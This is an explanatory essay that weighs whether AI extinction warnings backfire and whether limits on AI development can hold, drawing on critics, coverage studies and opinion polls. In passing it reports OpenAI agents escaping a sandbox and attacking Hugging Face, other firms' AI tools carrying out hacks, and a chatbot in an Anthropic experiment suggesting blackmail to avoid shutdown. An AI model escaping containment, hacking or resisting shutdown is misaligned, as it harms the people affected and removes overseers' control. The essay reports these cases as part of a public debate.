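# Do warnings of AI catastrophe backfire, and can AI development be restricted at all?

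## What are the two arguments, and who makes them?

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, including people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Critics respond with two arguments. The first is that the warnings do harm because they are spectacle, serve the AI companies, put people off or speed up the race to build AI. The second is that limits on AI development cannot hold because too much money is at stake and the technology is too widely available.

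People often claim both that warnings of AI catastrophe backfire and that AI development can't be restricted, but neither claim implies the other. The first is about how a message affects its audience, and the second is about what governments and companies can enforce. A warning could do good even if no pause is possible, for example by drawing money and talent into safety research. And a critic who finds talk of extinction a harmful distraction may be fully confident in regulators. Real people hold each of the four possible combinations of views, or something close to it.

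David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejects both the warnings and the limits. He has blamed consumers' low opinion of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," using a mostly hostile label for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks and others replied that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In making that argument, they grant that American companies could slow down but deny that it would do any good.

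Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing modern AI, used to accept the warnings of catastrophe but doubt that development could be stopped. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. That May, Fortune (2023) reported that he placed himself in the camp that sees an existential risk and called a pause "utterly unrealistic". In remarks published by MIT Sloan, he granted that stopping might be rational but said it was naive to expect it, given the competition between companies and countries. He said in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* that there was "too much economic gain from going fast", and that the main task was to work out how to make AI benevolent. By September 2026 his position had changed, and WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) introduced him as a researcher joining the call to slow down.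 His change is weaker evidence that a slowdown is feasible than it looks, because a person can join such a call and still doubt that anyone will heed it.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks regulation is worth having but that talk of extinction misdirects it. In a passage that Prospect magazine quotes, he wrote that rules built around "a future fantasy" lead people to give up on governing the technology in front of them. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how news coverage determines who counts as an expert on AI. Both critics care most about present harms, which are those AI causes now or soon, such as lost jobs, bias, fraud and harm to children. Someone can believe that rules against those harms can work without believing that a state could halt the training of the largest models, so Stilgoe fits this combination only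 in part.

Other people want the public alarmed and AI development stopped. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, and she sees little danger in involving the public.

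The two claims are linked in practice, because whether a limit on AI development can hold depends partly on political will, and warnings are one way to create it. A critic who is wrong about the effect of warnings may therefore also be wrong about whether governments can enforce a limit.

The motives of the people who warn are a separate question. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) describes cynics' suspicions that company heads who ask for a slowdown want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cosy cartel, or a way to forestall outside regulation. The column calls these suspicions natural but still concludes that slowing down is right. The digital rights group Fight for the Future took a similar position in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), asking Congress for strict regulation that does not entrench the largest companies or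 undermine open-source models.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, so the term includes some outcomes that people survive. The worry is less about today's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) than about the superintelligence that may follow them, a hypothetical AI that outthinks even the most capable people. Most extinction warnings are about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, the system follows the instructions of a person who is using it to do harm.

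Two more terms, compute and open-weight models, matter for whether limits can hold. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, names growing compute as a driver of AI's rapid advance, along with better algorithms and larger datasets, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary of the same report, and no authority can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

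### What would count as a restriction

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Many measures would serve that end, from having outsiders on site to outlawing a technology, and the claim that "restriction cannot work" means something different for each of them.

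Outside evaluation is the mildest limit. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has promised to give a team of independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check safety practices and report incidents, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluation doesn't slow AI development by itself, but it lets outsiders see whether a company keeps its other promises. A single company can adopt it without waiting for rivals, so the claim that limits cannot hold has little force here.

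Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expects progress to stay rapid under pacing but thinks it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). The obstacles are more serious at this level. Competitors would have to agree on a speed, which competition law may forbid. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

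Licensing would require a company to get an authority's approval before it releases a model. Hinton's version, described in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, would copy the American drug regulator by requiring companies to give an independent body good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. American senators were considering a looser version in September 2026, with government-backed testing and a power for courts to block the most dangerous releases, according to The Indian Express. The natural objection is that a licence binds only the companies a state can reach, which leaves out everyone else, especially developers abroad and people who have already downloaded models.

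A pause is a temporary halt to training models above some level, and a moratorium is a pause imposed by law or treaty. Pauses can be short or open-ended. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". A ban goes further and has no planned end. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

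Sceptics usually argue against the strictest measures in this range. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* summarises their case, though its headline disputes it. They argue that even if a pause is feasible in principle, it could hardly last, because the United States and China each fear falling behind. This argument is about sustaining a joint halt, so it has no bearing on whether evaluators can work inside a laboratory, and little on whether a country can license products sold within its borders. Hinton therefore did not contradict himself when he called a pause unrealistic in 2023 and later asked for a regulator like those for drugs.

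Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between countries would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own more capable successors, would be harder still.

### The warnings from 2023 to mid-2026

Prospect traces predictions that machines would destroy humanity back through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to a Czech play of 1920. The predictions became a political campaign in March 2023, when an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 27,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

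No leading laboratory paused. More than three years later, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that a coordinated slowdown still had "little precedent" in the industry. Critics can fairly cite this as a failure, but the letter was a request, with no law behind it and no way to check who complied. Its failure is therefore some evidence about voluntary restraint among competitors in 2023, but very little about rules with penalties. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense at that time.

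The next public appeal, in May 2023, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about pauses could all sign it.

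Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were far more specific. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. They argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. They also argue that developers cannot inspect what a neural network is planning, because they grow networks through training instead of designing them, and that a system able to rewrite itself may not keep the goals it was trained to have. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should be ready to enforce limits on compute by destroying data centres from the air.

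For about a decade before this, the movement's wealthy donors had mostly addressed elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging universities, think tanks and governments to take existential risk seriously. From 2025 some of the movement's groups turned to paid online video. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. But one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

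Some of this material never mentions extinction, and some is openly designed to provoke a reaction. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

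### September 2026

The events that put extinction on front pages began in July. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose system was responsible. OpenAI then announced that the system was its own and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026).

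The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but it mattered because no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* points out that earlier arguments about catastrophe had often concerned hypothetical future systems. This incident involved an existing system acting on real computers. It is good evidence that misaligned behaviour happens in practice, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require far greater capabilities.

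Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Amodei signed it. After its security incidents, OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models on its own and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

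Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he was optimistic about coordination, but thought that preventing a global race might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

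Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and the details mostly support him. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later. His account is evidence of what his colleagues believe, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

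The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of preventing misalignment), wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The estimate is his own, not the company's, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Hinton told the BBC the same week that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His two remarks deserve equal weight, because the figure is an informed judgement that no one has a method for checking.

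Then the company heads spoke, all within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, calling for AI to improve more slowly but stressing that he did not mean a halt. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though Musk had signed the letter of March 2023. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to admit outside evaluators too. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. In July he had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

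President Trump and others then objected. Late that Saturday night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that the appeal had been "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn public rules to the companies' advantage.

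## Are the warnings a spectacle that serves AI companies and hides present harms?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is one version of an older suspicion that extinction warnings are good for business. Companies don't normally advertise that their products could be deadly, so anyone who holds this suspicion has to explain how AI companies gain from the warnings. The usual explanation is that alarming claims win coverage, because people pay more attention to threats than to good news. On this account, the coverage makes the product look immensely powerful, since only such a machine could end humanity. Investors then want a stake in it, and governments defer to the few people who seem to understand it.

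The idea that criticism can work as advertising comes from Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype about its target, as *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises it. Such a critic accepts the seller's account of what a product can do and disputes only whether that is good. One of Vinsel's targets was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who had promoted the idea that social media designers could give two billion people thoughts they never intended to have, an ability advertisers would value. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Vinsel pointed out that Harris had no evidence that designers can do this.

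Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article in April 2023, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Altman had been telling interviewers that he was a little scared of AI and the bad case was "lights out for all of us". She concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing". She quoted Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring customers off.

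Criti-hype can do damage even when the critic is sincere. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software whose makers say it can read people's feelings. A rule that only banned its use on protesters would leave job applicants unprotected. It would also imply that the software works as its makers claim, which could speed its adoption in hiring. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act reflected worries about mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners shifted the text towards harms that emotion AI actually causes.

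Vinsel's charge depends on the seller's claims being false or inflated, though. Emotion AI is an easy case, because there is good reason to doubt that it does what its makers promise. But some of the claims about frontier models are true. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, so a critic who says that such systems are powerful is repeating a fact. The charge has more force with superintelligence, which is still a forecast, because someone who predicts extinction has to assume that the companies will build what they have promised their investors.

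In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the companies' own warnings "doom trolling". He was responding to Anthropic's report "When AI builds itself", about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine a slick white paper in which Ford warns that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and says it can do nothing about it while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He wants AI companies to act like other makers of consumer products by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and stating that they have no intention of causing an existential disaster.

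In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss how to respond to evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than dispute the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies now use a new method. They draw attention to harms that haven't happened, so that documented ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of AI systems seem able to control them. He thinks Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop California's plans for high-speed rail.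 Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they conspired.

Other critics put more of the blame on journalists. Bender argues that reporters defer to people inside the industry, whether they promise utopia or catastrophe, and ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Prospect gives an example from September 2026, when Hinton defended the 10 per cent estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The presenter could answer only "Wow. Oh my god." and did not ask where the number came from. The same article suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth, in which case the spectacle can continue without anybody lying. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Karl Bode (2026) wrote that the tech industry had talked the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from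 Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) complained that the public, offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, is expected to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

### How much of the news is about extinction?

In the best available count, which runs to late 2024, few news articles about AI reported existential risks, although these critics describe a press full of doomsday stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that reported some harm and to sort the harms into types. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of those articles, or under 3 per cent of the whole collection. Harms to society, mainly economic damage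 and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal harms such as breaches of privacy and discrimination in 32.9 per cent.

One figure does support Lennard. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86 per cent of the articles, so extinction got about four times as much coverage as the energy and water that data centres consume. The count can't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of environmental damage. It is also rough, because the model put about 15 per cent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories and the researchers couldn't collect articles behind paywalls.

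Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles about AI harms, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 per cent. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries, found that when outlets in the United States covered failures of AI safety, those on the right focused on extinction and loss of control, while those on the left wrote about safeguards that users can easily break.

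*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and language of warning became up to three times as common. But much of this was vague talk of "AI risks" that didn't specify any risk. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American coverage of AI is unusually cautionary compared with other regions, but much of the difference disappears once the analysis allows for how negative North American news is in general. This suggests that journalists' habits explain the cautionary tone at least as much as AI companies' publicity does.

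Bender's complaint about who gets to speak has better support, although the main figures are old. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, finds a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discuss their own tools. If companies relied on fear to sell AI, we would expect those articles to be more frightening than the others.

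If warnings are a spectacle that wins publicity, Anthropic should get a lot of coverage, because it has emphasized the dangers of AI more than its competitors have. The media-measurement firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 per cent. Altman received 33 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders and Amodei 4 per cent. This is weak evidence, since ChatGPT was by far the best-known product and Altman has issued plenty of warnings too, but it suggests that warnings alone don't win coverage.

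All these counts stop before September 2026. That month, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an "esoteric debate" became a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of others. A count for that month would surely show a much larger share for extinction. Bode and Lennard both wrote that month, and they may well be right about the weeks they describe.

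### Newport's dilemma

Newport argues that the companies' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they truly believe that their products might cause widespread harm, up to human extinction, they must stop at once and use everything they have to stop every other laboratory too. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

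The companies answer that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. Newport's Ford example makes this sound ridiculous, but it overlooks a difference in who is at risk. A burning truck hurts the people in and around it, so Ford can end the danger from its trucks by recalling them. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so a company could leave the business without making anyone safer.

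It is harder to say whether that is the actual situation. There has to be a real rival close enough behind to build the same thing at about the same time. The company that stays has to be more careful in ways that change the outcome. Its presence also must not push the others to go faster, and some critics say it does. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to believe all of this, so its word is weak evidence.

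A company that meets these conditions still satisfies only half of what Newport demands, because he says that believers must also try to stop everyone else. A company that keeps building only because rivals would otherwise win should be very keen on rules that bind all of them, including rules that cost it money.

The dilemma's wording is another weakness. On the first branch, the companies believe that their technology "might" cause disaster, and on the second, they don't believe that it is "likely" to. A company that thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely fits both. This seems to be Amodei's position. He told CNN in September that there was some chance of things going badly but that it was not so high, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column. Newport could reply that even a small chance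 of killing everyone is reason enough to stop, and that regulators would not let any other industry take that risk. That reply is strong, but it is a charge of recklessness, and a reckless company can still be honest about the danger.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Critics who think the warnings serve AI companies disagree about how. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies talk about distant dangers to escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they do it to obtain regulation that protects their lead. His reasoning is that rules can shut out newcomers, because testing and paperwork cost a small company about as much as a large one. A company could want both things, say mandatory tests that it already passes and no liability for damage, but evidence for one of these motives doesn't support the other.

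Meta is a difficult case for the view that fear sells AI. It builds large models and had the same reason as OpenAI to advertise their power. Yet Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called the rhetoric of doomers "dangerous and unethical", as Weiss-Blatt reported. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Sacks's version explains this better than the marketing version, because Meta gave away open-weight models, which strict rules would have hit hard.

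Some people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell, such as Hinton and Coxon, who both gave up jobs in the industry. Swoboda and colleagues note that the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups, who don't share the executives' interests. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly argues that if charities wanted the public's money, it was odd of them to choose a niche, unintuitive subject and spend years researching it.

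Weiss-Blatt thinks the worst offenders are people outside the companies, because Altman at least has a product, whereas for a professional doomer "AI panic" is the product. Her best example is the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter. The Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in funding in 2021. Money like that gives an organisation a reason to keep warning, but it doesn't explain why the warnings began, or why professors signed a one-sentence statement and went back to work. The profit motive therefore fails as a general explanation of why people say that AI could kill everyone, though it may still explain why company executives say it.

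The best evidence about executives is what they ask governments to do, and that record doesn't look much like a campaign to frighten legislators into action. Swoboda and colleagues describe technology executives who argue for self-regulation and resist binding rules, as executives in other industries have long done. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down their dangers, so Kayser-Bril's comparison applies to the companies' purpose but not their method. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the American financial regulator, alleging that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted officials to fear its technology would have little reason to use such agreements.

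Dave Karpf makes the most careful version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a line-by-line study of Amodei's September essay. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks the concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay". He argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic. The government would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, and the companies would still largely regulate themselves.

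Karpf is particularly critical of the plan to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. Entry-level jobs at the company advertise salaries of around $400,000. He argues that the money to match those salaries would come from people with a stake in Anthropic, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in fraud. He prefers a suggestion from Lina Khan that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

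These are good objections to the plan, but they don't reveal much about the motive behind it. A company that sincerely thought its own safety practices were the best available would want its rivals to adopt them, and so would a company that wanted to burden its rivals. The two motives would lead to different positions only on measures that would hurt Anthropic itself, such as liability or evaluators whom the government appoints and pays. Karpf complains that the essay offers no such measures.

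### Do the warnings distract readers?

Even if everyone who warns of AI catastrophe is sincere, the warnings could do damage by drawing attention away from present harms. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,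 a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested (69), and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

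| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
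| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting them from it. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

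One result, however, is consistent with distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it, so chance is the likelier explanation, but the paper's title is stronger than its results justify. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

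### Do the warnings distract institutions?

A survey participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes as grave concerns, because a high rating for one doesn't lower the other. But parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, foundations have limited money, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Institutions could therefore neglect present harms even if every reader still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, takes the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

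The limited evidence about institutions mostly does not show that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues report that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as extinction became a bigger topic, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. For instance, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. However, foundations take months to arrange such grants, so the 2023 grant, made three months after the extinction statement, may reflect earlier priorities.

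The same paper sets out the distraction argument formally, so that each part can be checked:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.
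2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes now.

It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues find a flaw in each of these arguments. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear, and may also explain why the fear grew. Executives do have a large say in policy, but so did executives in other industries long before anyone discussed superintelligence. The paper's evidence on how companies frame the debate is weak. It notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but an apology for one product reveals little about what a company tells legislators.

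They also dispute the second premise, because attention and money are not always a fixed sum. This objection works well against the part about investment, since a richer industry could pay for work on both kinds of harm, but less well against the part about legislation. Legislatures pass few laws on any subject, so if political leaders devoted their bills to future systems, present harms would very probably be neglected. The argument therefore rests mainly on premise 1(d), which is also the weakest premise because the record contradicts it most directly.

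In the clearest case, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues excuse this by arguing that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors,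 works at the Future of Life Institute, and their paper's examples date from 2023 and 2024.

Kayser-Bril makes the best case for premise 1(d), using a European example. A 2021 European Commission document on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. The Commission's language did change, but ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the Act whether or not anyone was talking about extinction. Kayser-Bril cites no document or official connecting the speech to the push to weaken the Act.

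## Do extinction warnings persuade people or put them off?

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters at the start of June 2026. Of these voters, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues.

Whether extinction warnings "work" depends on which effect is meant. They can change what people believe about AI, how much they worry about it, and its salience, meaning how high they rank it among the problems they care about. They can also lead people to act, for instance by voting or writing to a legislator. Most polls measure belief and worry, while politicians respond mainly to salience and action.

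In Jain's poll, voters who thought extinction likely were barely more inclined than others to put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. AI was therefore a priority for about 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. These shares are rough because of rounding, but most of the voters who prioritised AI did not think extinction was likely and must have had other reasons.

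### Why fear might fail

Some people who take the danger seriously think extinction is the wrong thing to talk to the public about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this on psychological grounds. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, and their co-authors are from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

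Extinction warnings may put people off for three reasons. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. On this account, people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but most then push it away. The second is that people remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. No one has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine a child growing too attached to a chatbot. The third is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic to them.

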